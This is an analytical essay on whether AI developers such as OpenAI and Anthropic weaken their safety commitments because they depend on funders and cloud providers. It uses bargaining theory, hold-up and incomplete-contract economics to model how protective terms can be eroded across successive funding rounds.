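# Safety commitments and dependence on a single funder or partner

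## Safety commitments, the partners behind them and what counts as erosion

In March 2019 the AI developer OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company to take investors' money and capped their returns. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It abolished the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success.

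Organizations that commit to a mission often need a partner to supply what they cannot produce themselves, such as money, computing power or a route to customers. The partner has its own interests, and the two sides renegotiate whenever the organization needs more. Observers may suspect that the safety promises weaken a little each time because the organization cannot walk away. This suspicion combines three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that the text became weaker, that dependence caused the change, and that safety suffered.

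OpenAI's profit cap shows why a change in a commitment's text, the cause of that change and its effect on safety need to be judged separately. The text did become weaker, but OpenAI gave two different reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it now needed, required conventional equity, which sounds like dependence. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. That sounds more like a response to competition. The cap governed who gets the money, so its effect on safety was indirect. It may have weakened the incentive to put profit before caution, but nobody has measured this.

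### Why a mission needs a partner

In its first years OpenAI relied on donations, which by its own account came to $137 million in cash, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would cost about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash it had been given. So it raised a little over $100 million from investors and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By May 2025 Altman was writing that making the company's services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

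Much of this money goes to computing. Anthropic, a rival developer, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). By November it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported from an amended stock-market filing.

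Few companies can sell computing in such amounts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reported in early 2026 that Meta had no cloud division, so the list of possible suppliers is even shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the computing they used.

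Microsoft, Amazon and Google develop their own AI models, so they compete with the AI developers they fund. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes deals in which the developer had to spend a large part of the partner's investment on that partner's cloud. Contractual commitments and technical barriers made it hard to switch to another provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud.

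The risks were also unequal. One cloud company noted that it could resell the data-center capacity or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. A developer that loses its supplier during a training run has no comparable fallback. In bargaining theory terms, the cloud company had a good outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good and deals elsewhere. This differs from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets while the talks continue without a deal.

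Partners also bring customers. McEachran (2026) found in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google. In the first nine months of 2026, 48% went through cloud providers.

### The organizations

OpenAI began in 2015 with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints its directors.

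Microsoft has been OpenAI's main corporate backer since 2019 and was for years its exclusive cloud provider. A deal in October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." Google owns about 14% of the company, and its contract caps that stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon is another large investor. Anthropic therefore depends on several suppliers, whereas OpenAI depended on one in its early years.

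Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, grew out of a company that Google bought in 2014 for reportedly more than $500 million. Google both owns and funds it, so it has no outside partner to bargain with. Epoch AI presumes that it runs mostly on Google's chips.

### Who can change a promise

A *committed party* is an organization that has bound itself to a mission or a safety rule. A *protective term* is a clause, rule or pledge that limits what the committed party or its partner may do, for the sake of the mission. OpenAI's cap on investor profits was a protective term, and so is a rule against releasing a dangerous model. Protective terms differ in who must agree to change them, which determines how a partner could weaken them.

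Contract terms need the agreement of both parties. OpenAI negotiated the cap in advance with each investor, and all investors and employees signed a statement that the company's duty to its founding charter came before their own returns. To remove such a term, a partner needs the committed party's signature and can offer money for it, so contracts are the obvious place to look for the effects of bargaining power. Outsiders sometimes have a say too. OpenAI's board decided to keep the nonprofit in control of the business after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

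A company can change its own policy without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a scaling policy, a set of published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic's change log (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and no investor or cloud provider had to sign any of them. A partner might still pressure the company in private, which would leave much less evidence than a renegotiated contract.

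A company can drop a public pledge without anyone's formal consent. OpenAI declared in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. It could drop that pledge by saying so, or by never mentioning it again. Breaking a pledge may hurt a company's reputation somewhat, but often no one can say exactly when the pledge lapsed.

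One promise can fall into more than one of these categories. The 100-fold cap was a contract term, but the expectation that later investors would get lower caps, which appeared in the same announcement, was only a public statement about deals not yet made.

### When a revision counts as erosion

A revision counts as *erosion* if it permits something the earlier text forbade or removes a right from the body that guards the mission. It counts as strengthening if it forbids something the earlier text allowed or gives that body a new right. Any other revision is neutral. The classification does not depend on the motive for the change or the company's label for it.

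An invented clause might read, "The company will release no model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and the safety board may veto any release." Here are five ways to rewrite it.

| Revision | What changes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside laboratory" becomes "an outside laboratory or the company's own staff" | The company may release a model that no outsider has tested | Erosion |
| "May veto" becomes "may comment on" | The board loses a right | Erosion |
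| "Release" becomes "release or use internally" in both places | The ban and the veto now cover internal use | Strengthening |
| A footnote defines "laboratory" the way everyone already understood it | Nothing | Neutral |
| The outside test disappears, but every release now needs the board's written approval | A prohibition goes and the board gains power | One erosion and one strengthening |

The last row has two entries because there is no common scale for comparing the loss of a test with a stronger board, so a single net result would depend on how the assessor chose to weigh them.

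Anthropic's log includes both a weakened commitment and a strengthened one. In May 2025 the company made what it called a minor revision to the list of attackers that one of its security standards need not stop. The old text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A security program with no protection against a skilled employee acting alone could now comply, so the change is erosion, even if it is small. Version 3.2, in April 2026, strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to guard its mission, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

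It is harder to say whether a clarification counts as erosion. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and the company specified the growth of capabilities. If it had always meant that, the commitment stayed the same. But researcher productivity is probably easier to double, so anyone who had relied on that stricter reading was left with a weaker commitment than they expected.

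### Weaker text, weaker practice

A company can loosen its rules and end up safer. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of model testing from three months to six. Under the rule above, this counts as erosion, because a five-month gap had been a violation and no longer was. Anthropic explained that its latest round had run three days late, that the extra time had produced better tests, and that the short interval encouraged rushed ones. This is plausible, but a company that simply wanted to test less often would say the same, and an outsider can't distinguish the two cases from the log alone.

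The same entry illustrates the opposite problem, in which the policy's wording stayed the same but some of Anthropic's tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed these problems. The public learned of them because Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the result.

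Outside assessments mostly have the same blind spot. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published grades for nine AI companies from seven outside reviewers. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so they could assess texts better than conduct. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to discount the tone, but it matters less for the finding, which anyone can check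 by comparing the old and new policies.

### What dependence predicts

If dependence causes safety commitments to erode, protective terms should weaken when the organization that made them is most in need and hold when it has alternatives. Need depends on how much money or computing the organization must find, how soon, and how many others could provide it. Each revision can be dated and classified, then compared with the organization's need on that date. The dependence explanation is less convincing if a term is weakened just after new suppliers appear, if a company refuses to weaken its terms when its need is greatest, or if companies that need no partner drop the same promises as companies that do.

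Dependence on an outside supplier cannot fully explain the retreat from pause commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on their parent companies' computing, yet they loosened their commitments along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs.

The removal of the cap on returns is a more ambiguous case. OpenAI removed it in the same transaction that ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, while also turning to suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Its dependence on Microsoft was therefore falling at the time, so that dependence is a poor explanation for the change. But OpenAI needed more capital than ever before, and if every investor able to provide it insists on ordinary shares, the company can't keep the cap even with ten investors to choose from.

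## How having no alternative weakens a party in bargaining

The suspicion that dependence makes an organization lose its protective terms rests on bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how two sides divide the gains from a deal. The theory only partly supports this. In the simplest model, a party with no alternative always gets worse terms. In later models, having no alternative may make no difference, while running short of cash during the talks can do severe harm.

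### Splitting the gains

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, describes how John Nash analysed bargaining between two parties in 1950. Nash assumed that both were fully rational and equally skilled, so the result depended only on how each valued the possible deals, including gambles between deals, and on what each would have without one. Economists had long doubted that such a bargain had a predictable result, which they attributed to "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, left the matter to psychology.

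Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, (u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂), where u₁ and u₂ are what they get from the deal and q₁ and q₂ are what they get without one. When they are dividing money and value every dollar equally, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, and they split the rest in half.

Suppose an AI lab and a funder can create something worth 100 together. Without a deal, the funder could earn 20 by investing elsewhere and the lab could get 40 from another backer, so the deal adds 40. If they split that gain equally, the lab ends up with 60 and the funder with 40. If the lab had no other backer, the deal would add 80, and an equal split would leave the lab with 40 and the funder with 60. Losing its fallback therefore reduces the lab's share by 20, even though it contributes the same as before.

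The 100 stands for everything the two sides care about, converted into one unit. A lab that gets 40 instead of 60 might accept less money, sell more of its shares or give up a protective term, and the formula does not predict which. A lab that cares strongly about a safety rule could keep it and give up more equity instead. So even clear proof that a lab bargained from weakness would not show that it accepted weaker safety terms as a result.

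### The cost of waiting

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling that Nash left out. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can go on forever, but a share is worth less to each player the later it arrives. Each player has a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 a round later. A player with a δ of 0.95 loses 5% of the value by waiting a round, and one with a δ of 0.8 loses 20%.

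Players in this model ignore empty threats, such as calling an offer final when the player making it would rather keep bargaining if the offer were rejected. Game theorists call a set of strategies that doesn't rely on empty threats a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Rubinstein proved that this game has only one.

It follows from two conditions. Let x be the share the lab keeps when it proposes, and y the share the funder keeps when the funder proposes. The lab has to offer the funder only as much as the funder would get by refusing and proposing next, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning the funder offers the lab 1 − y = δ₁x. Combining the two gives the first proposer's share:

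x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If an impatient lab (discount factor 0.8) proposes first to a patient funder (0.95), the lab's share is 0.05/0.24, or about 21%. If the funder proposes first, the lab gets about 17%. As the time between offers shrinks, the order of proposals stops mattering and the lab's share approaches about 19%. If the lab were as patient as the funder, it would get 51% by going first. In every case they agree in the first round, so the lab never runs out of money. It accepts less because both sides know how much waiting would hurt it.

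Small changes in a lab's ability to wait therefore have a large effect on its share. A lab that raised enough cash to halve its loss from each round of delay, from 20% to 10%, would increase its share from 21% to 34% without finding a new partner.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs a player a fixed amount, which is closer to the position of a company with monthly bills for wages and computing. If the player with the lower cost proposes first, that player takes the whole pie. If the player with the higher cost proposes first, it keeps only an amount equal to the other's cost for one round. For example, a lab that loses 3 a round to a funder's 2 would get 2 out of 100 if it proposed first. Real deals are unlikely to be this extreme, which is a reason not to read precise shares off any of these formulas.

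A party that could bind itself would avoid much of this weakness. If the lab could make it impossible to accept less than 60, the most the funder could get would be the remaining 40. Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that limits a player's later choices in a way the player cannot undo, and, like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often make one. By this definition, most of what AI companies call safety commitments are not commitments. If a company can rewrite its scaling policy on its own, the policy gives it little basis for refusing when a funder asks for a change.

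### Alternatives that change nothing

The lab can take the other backer's offer only by ending the talks, but the calculation that gave the lab 60 or 40 implicitly assumes that the lab benefits from that offer during the negotiation.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses the sale of a house to explain the difference between a disagreement point and an outside option. The seller can go on living in the house while haggling, which is part of the seller's disagreement point and makes the seller less hurried. A second buyer's money is an outside option because the seller gets it only by breaking off with the first buyer.

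Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein, Avner Shaked, John Sutton and Asher Wolinsky developed the outside option principle in a series of papers in the 1980s. Under this principle, an alternative changes the deal only if it is better than what its owner would have got anyway, because the other side knows that nobody would leave a deal worth 50 to take one worth 40. If the alternative is better, its owner gets exactly its value and the other side keeps the rest.

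*Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) describes an economist who is negotiating pay with one university and has a fixed offer from another. If the first university would have paid $100,000 anyway, a rival offer of $90,000 does not change the salary, while one of $110,000 raises it to exactly $110,000.

To apply the principle to the split of 100, assume that the lab and the funder are equally patient and that neither earns or loses anything else while they bargain. If neither had an alternative, each would get 50. The table compares the two ways of counting alternatives.

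| Lab's alternative | Funder's alternative | Lab gets, if alternatives count as the disagreement point | Lab gets, under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 0 | 70 | 15 | 30 |

Losing a backer worth 40 costs the lab 20 under the first method and nothing under the second. If the principle is right, having only one possible funder does not by itself make a lab weak. The lab is weak if the funder has a much better use for its money, as in the last row, or if the lab can't afford to wait.

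A long impasse can hurt the lab more than the lack of another backer. Suppose the impasse would cost the lab 20, while the funder would earn 20 by renting out the computing it had set aside for the lab. These are payoffs during the talks, so Nash's formula applies to them, and the lab gets 30 instead of 50 while the funder gets 70. Half of the lab's loss comes from its own costs during the impasse and half from the funder's rental income. Lacking another backer did not reduce the lab's share when that share was 50, but an outside offer of 40 would now help, because the funder would have to raise its own offer from 30 to match it. The outside money has to arrive in time, though, and a lab with two months of cash gets little help from a funding round that takes six.

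When two parties renegotiate a contract, the old terms usually stay in force while they talk, so continuing under the old contract is their disagreement point. A lab that can keep working under those terms has no need to hurry, even if it has only one funder, but its position is much worse if its next model needs more computing than the old contract provides. Judging whether dependence explains a concession therefore requires knowing how long the lab could have carried on without a new deal, as well as how many other partners it had.

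The same distinction affects the price of waiving a protective term. Wickelgren discusses a stylized court case in which a mining company had a duty to restore a farmer's topsoil. The work would have cost the company $30,000 and was worth $8,000 to the farmer. If they split the difference, the company would pay $19,000 to escape the duty. But restoring the soil would end the bargaining, so the farmer's right is an outside option, and the company needs to offer only $8,000. A duty to deliver coal every month is different, because the buyer can insist on deliveries and keep bargaining. By analogy, a lab could charge a partner more for giving up a standing right, such as a veto over every release, than for a right it can use only once.

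### When a missing alternative still hurts

Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways in which talks can fail: one side walks out, an outside event cuts them short, or they continue forever. The outside option principle applies to walking out. If the main danger is an outside event, such as a market crash that could end the negotiation on any day, both sides will consider what they would have after a breakdown. That becomes the disagreement point, and Nash's equal split of the gains applies again. A lab with no other backer is then in a weak position, because it may end up without a deal even if neither side walks out.

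The principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve it. Shaked compared this to a bazaar, where a merchant can call out a lower price to a departing customer. Someone trading by telephone can hang up as soon as the other side refuses and call the next person, which gives whoever makes the first offer much more power. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared the two settings in an experiment, and the results broadly matched these predictions. Large funding deals take lawyers weeks to prepare, so they probably resemble the bazaar. Wickelgren makes a similar argument about lawsuits. After a defendant rejects a settlement offer, the plaintiff still has to wait for the court, which gives the defendant time to make another offer.

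### Do people bargain this way?

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle on students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. In the experiment, a player could leave the bargaining for an outside payment. The experimenters compared the students' deals with the principle's predictions and with those of the conventional method, which treats the outside payment as the disagreement point and splits the remaining gains equally. If one player has an alternative worth 40 out of 100 and the other has none, the conventional method gives the first player 70, while the principle gives about 50. The principle predicted the students' deals much better.

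Another possible reason is that people like equal splits, and the principle predicts roughly equal splits whenever the alternative is worth less than half. Later experiments suggest this preference is strong. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of being given them. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. Subjects still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. If executives behaved like this, a weak lab would do better than the formulas suggest, but professional negotiators with billions at stake may be more willing to use an advantage.

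Evidence from actual wages also counts against the simple version of the dependence argument. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of Austrian unemployment benefits, which are part of what workers can fall back on without a job. The usual Nash model predicts that wages should rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. They estimated a rise of less than one cent and could rule out a rise above three cents. The result held even for low-paid workers and those likely to face long unemployment.

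The outside option principle could explain this, since few people with a job would leave it for unemployment benefits. Another possible explanation is that employers set pay without considering what workers would otherwise do, and the researchers favor models of this kind. Austrian workers are in a very different position from AI labs, but the study is a reason not to assume that losing a fallback always leads to worse terms.

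### Expectations about where a party will turn

The outside option principle doesn't follow from rational bargaining alone. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) studied a seller who can trade with either of two buyers and talks to one at a time. One buyer values the good at h and the other at a lower amount, l. The seller's alternative to a deal with one buyer isn't a fixed sum, because it depends on how talks with the other would go. If all the players ignore earlier rounds, the price approaches the larger of h/2 and l as they become very patient, which is what the principle predicts. But if their behavior can depend on earlier rounds, the seller may get any price from h/2 to h.

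Suppose a lab is in the seller's position, with one funder for whom a deal is worth 100 and a second for whom it is worth 70. The principle implies that the lab gets 70. Yet the lab could get as little as 50 if everyone expects it to return to the same funder after failed talks, because the funders then have little reason to outbid each other. It could also get close to 100 if the first funder expects that refusing a demanding offer will send the lab into long, fruitless talks with the second, delaying any deal. If the lab met a randomly chosen funder in each round, the least it could get would be between 60 and 67.

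Abreu and Manea recover the principle by assuming that failed talks with a buyer don't make a sale to that same buyer much more likely, and that the seller doesn't approach a buyer in the hope that talks will fail. They leave it to researchers to judge whether these conditions suit a given market. The first is doubtful for a lab whose software runs on one company's cloud. The lab may well return to that company after every quarrel, and if everyone knows this, a second supplier gives it little leverage.

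Other variations make the outcome even harder to predict. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* examines talks in which chance determines whether a party can leave after a refusal. When the alternatives are of middling value, a range of deals is possible, some of them after a delay. An alternative can even harm the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer who values it little can normally reveal this by stalling, but stalling is a less useful signal if the seller can give up and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good highly then become less willing to accept at once, which leaves the seller worse off.

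### Hold-up, in both directions

A partnership can change the alternatives each side started with. A lab may have several funders to choose from at first, then spend years adapting its software to its chosen funder's chips.

An asset built for one partner earns more with that partner than it would anywhere else. Once its owner has paid for it, the partner can demand a share of the difference by threatening to leave. Economists call this hold-up, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analyzed it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) examined the history of General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies, and again traced the danger to investments made for a particular partner.

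Oliver Williamson reached similar conclusions in a different way. In his 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, he argued that economists had treated the firm as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and needed to combine economics with the study of organizations. He called the change from a market with many bidders to a relationship in which each side has only the other the "fundamental transformation".

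Suppose the lab and the funder can create 100 in value together, but only if the lab first spends 30 rewriting its software for the funder's chips. Neither has an alternative, and both can wait equally long. If they agree on the split before the lab spends the money, they divide the net gain of 70 equally and get 35 each. If they negotiate afterward, the 30 is gone whether or not they reach a deal, so they split the full 100 equally. The funder then gets 50 and the lab keeps 20 after its costs, which means that negotiating later shifts 15 from the lab to the funder.

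Fear of this can also prevent useful investments. If the rewriting cost 60, it would still be worth doing, since it produces 100. But a lab that expected to get only 50 afterwards would lose 10, so it wouldn't start without some protection.

The funder faces the same problem when it alone invests. If it spends 30 on a data center that suits only this lab, the funder ends up with 20 and the lab with 50. If both sides spend 30 before bargaining, each ends up with 20, the same as if they had settled everything in advance. Mutual dependence can protect a lab better than independence would if both sides are about equally locked in.

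How far a funder is locked in depends on what it has built. A cloud company that can resell or reuse its data-center capacity has little risk of being locked in. If it can rent the capacity out during a dispute, it also improves its disagreement point, which still counts under the outside option principle. Products built around one lab's models are harder to redirect, and Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI partly because it built such products.

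Klein and colleagues saw two main defenses against hold-up, enforceable contracts and common ownership of the assets. They expected contracting costs to rise faster than ownership costs as assets became more specialized, which would push firms to merge. The AI partnerships the FTC studied combine the two defenses, since the cloud company takes a stake in the developer and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. This promise makes the developer more dependent, but it also protects a funder that has built capacity for a customer who might leave. It is not clear from the clause alone which purpose mattered more.

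Contracts cannot specify every future model, price or use, so some of this risk always remains. A protective term can add to it. If a lab has the right to cut off its partner's access to new models for the sake of its mission, the partner has to worry that the lab will use that right, or threaten to, in an ordinary dispute about money. The more the partner has built on those models, the more it will pay to have the term removed or narrowed, even if it has no objection to the safety goal.

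## Why protective terms might be given up round by round

If a funder wants to end a lab's veto over releases and the lab says no, the old contract stays in force, including the veto, whether or not the lab has another backer or much cash. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a party who prefers the status quo may be able to keep it just by being unavailable for negotiation. So weakness alone can't explain why a lab would lose a protective term it already has. The lab must also want something new from the funder, and the funder must refuse to provide it unless the lab gives up the old term.

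### Tying an old term to new money

An AI lab usually signs a contract that pays for one generation of models, then needs more money and computing for the next a year or two later. The funder can't cancel the lab's veto, but it can refuse to pay for the next model until the lab gives the veto up. Once the old money is nearly gone, keeping the veto is worth little, because the old contract won't pay for any more models that the veto could apply to.

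Schelling pointed out that bargaining power can depend on whether two subjects are discussed together. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. But if the other side's delegates are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars, it has to save the threat for another occasion. Likewise, a funder that brings up the veto separately, with no new money at stake, has little to bargain with.

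### Paying to keep the term

Even a lab in urgent need of money might keep a protective term. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely and pay each other will reach the arrangement with the highest total value, regardless of who held which rights at the start. A lab that values a term more than the funder values its removal should therefore keep it and give the funder something else instead.

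*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) shows how bargaining can fail to produce the better outcome. In its example, an entrepreneur owns 10% of a project and an investor owns the rest. Continuing the project would lose $80 but give the entrepreneur personal satisfaction worth $100, so continuing is better overall. An investor in control would still close it to avoid her $72 share of the loss. The entrepreneur would gain $92 from continuing, after his own $8 share of the loss, so both would benefit if he paid her between $72 and $92 to keep it open. But he has no money, which is presumably why he needed an investor. His stake in the project may be too small to cover the payment, and he can't transfer his satisfaction to her. Similarly, a lab can't pay a supplier with its concern for safety, however much it cares about a term.

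Suppose a new round would leave a lab 40 better off than carrying on under its old contract, while the funder would just break even on the money itself. The funder can hold out for half the lab's gain, so it wants concessions worth 20. The old contract contains a protective term that the lab values at 30, and removing it would be worth 20 to the funder. A lab with enough cash or shares pays 20, keeps the term and ends up 20 better off.

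If the lab can give the funder only 5 in other ways, it has to offer to give up the term. The lab loses 30 by doing so but is still 10 better off than without the round, so it agrees. The funder gets 20 either way. Together they gain 30 instead of 40, and the lab bears the whole difference. If the round were worth only 25 to the lab, it would turn down the money and keep the term.

The example assumes that the funder won't settle for the 5, although 5 is better than nothing. A patient funder could probably hold out for more from a lab that is running out of cash. There is some evidence that investors do push for terms that reduce the total. *Venture Capital Contracts*, by Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, estimates how the terms of start-ups' first financing rounds affected the start-ups' success. It finds that venture capitalists used their bargaining power to get terms more favorable to themselves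 than those that would have maximized the start-up's value.

Many terms can also be narrowed. If a term's value falls in proportion to the narrowing, the lab could pay its 5 and weaken the term by three-quarters, which would give the funder the other 15. The lab would then lose 27.5 instead of 30. A lab short of money may therefore prefer to grant an exemption or accept a looser definition, so its terms would shrink before they disappeared.

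Leading AI labs are worth many billions, and those with shares could offer them to funders in exchange for keeping protective terms. But shares often carry votes, so a lab that does this can lose control over its mission. A pure nonprofit has no shares to offer. A cap on investors' returns is especially hard to keep this way, because it makes each share less valuable to the funder and so reduces what the lab can offer in return.

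### Three rounds

Suppose the lab's contract has three protective terms: an outside test before each release, a board veto, and a limit on what the funder may do with the models. Each term is worth 30 to the lab, and removing it is worth 20 to the funder. The lab raises money three times, on the same figures as before, and each round starts from the contract agreed in the previous round. The table compares a lab that can never pay more than 5 with one that can pay 20 from the second round on.

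| Round | Lab that can always pay only 5 | Lab that can pay 5, then 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses the outside test, gains 10 overall | Loses the outside test, gains 10 overall |
| 2 | Loses the veto, gains 10 overall | Pays 20, keeps the veto, gains 20 overall |
| 3 | Loses the limit on use, gains 10 overall | Pays 20, keeps the limit, gains 20 overall |
| Result | Gains 30, has no terms left | Gains 50, has two terms left |

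In each round, the poorer lab accepts a deal that benefits it, but it ends up with no protection. The losses accumulate because the lab gives up the test in the first round. If it then refuses the second deal, it keeps the existing contract, which no longer includes the test.

The concessions stop if the lab can offer the funder something else instead, or if another funder would provide the same round in exchange for something worth 5 to the lab, since the first funder then has to match that offer. The lab may also value its last safeguard more than the others, because nothing else would catch a mistake. If that safeguard were worth 50 to the lab, the lab would refuse to give it up for a round worth 40. But a term can also become less valuable once another is lost. A board veto, for example, is less useful when no outside test informs the board about what it is approving, so a lab that has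 lost the test may give up the veto more easily.

A lab that later becomes rich could buy the test back, because the test is worth 30 to the lab and the funder would accept a little over 20. If the lab gave up a term only because it was short of money, it should try to recover the term once the shortage ends. A lab that becomes rich and never tries probably valued the term less than it had claimed.

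In this example the lab is still better off than if it had never raised the money. That can change if the lab takes on bills after one round that it can pay only with money from the next. Suppose it used the first round to sign computing contracts, and refusing the second would leave it 30 worse off. It would then accept the second round even if the funder demanded both remaining terms, because giving them up would cost 60 for funding worth 40, a net loss of 20 instead of 30. After two rounds the lab would have lost more than it had gained, even though accepting was the better choice each time.

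### What contracts leave open

A clause that rules out future changes would not reliably prevent this, because both signatories can agree to drop it. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found a similar limit in contracts that set out in advance how the parties will revise their terms of trade. Such procedures can achieve only a limited amount, because the two parties can always cancel the contract and write a new one.

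They also have a legitimate reason to renegotiate because contracts are incomplete. Hart's example is a 1980 agreement between IBM and Microsoft, which could hardly have specified what would happen if the internet took off. A lab's contract might require a test before each "release" but not cover a model used only inside the company. The term then remains in force unchanged while more and more of the lab's work falls outside it.

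The parties can't list every future case, so they agree on who will decide the ones they left out. Hart describes a model in which the investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about personal benefits from the project. The best contract gives the investor control in situations where putting money first does the least harm, and in enough of them for her to expect her money back. If the project is certain to repay her, she can lend the money and leave every decision to the entrepreneur.

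This could explain how a lab loses control without anyone exploiting its weakness. As funding rounds become larger relative to the lab's expected income, investors need control over more decisions before they can expect to recover their money. The lab could hand over a little more control each time, even if ten funders were competing to invest. A lab with reliable revenue could borrow instead and keep its protective terms.

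### The advantage of being unable to concede

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

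The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. A protective term in a contract between a lab and its funder involves no third party. Only the funder could hold the lab to the term, and the funder wants it removed. Schelling called a commitment to the other side a promise, and the side that receives a promise can waive it. The lab would be in a stronger position if changing the term required the consent of people who gain nothing from the deal, such as a regulator or outside trustees.

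A public pledge can work in a similar way if breaking it would damage the lab's reputation. For that to happen, outsiders have to know both what the lab promised and what it agreed to, but funding contracts are often confidential. Schelling noted that a negotiator may try to keep the public out of the talks when the other side has to answer to it.

Schelling also described ways to wear a commitment down. One is to argue that its wording is ambiguous, which lets the other side concede while claiming to have kept its word. A funder might therefore ask for a "clarification" rather than a repeal. Another is to proceed in steps too small to provoke a drastic response. A lab whose only sanction is to end the partnership is unlikely to do so over a slightly narrower definition. Schelling's remedy was to attach a small penalty to each small step. The lab could, for example, delay the funder's access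 to its next model after every breach.

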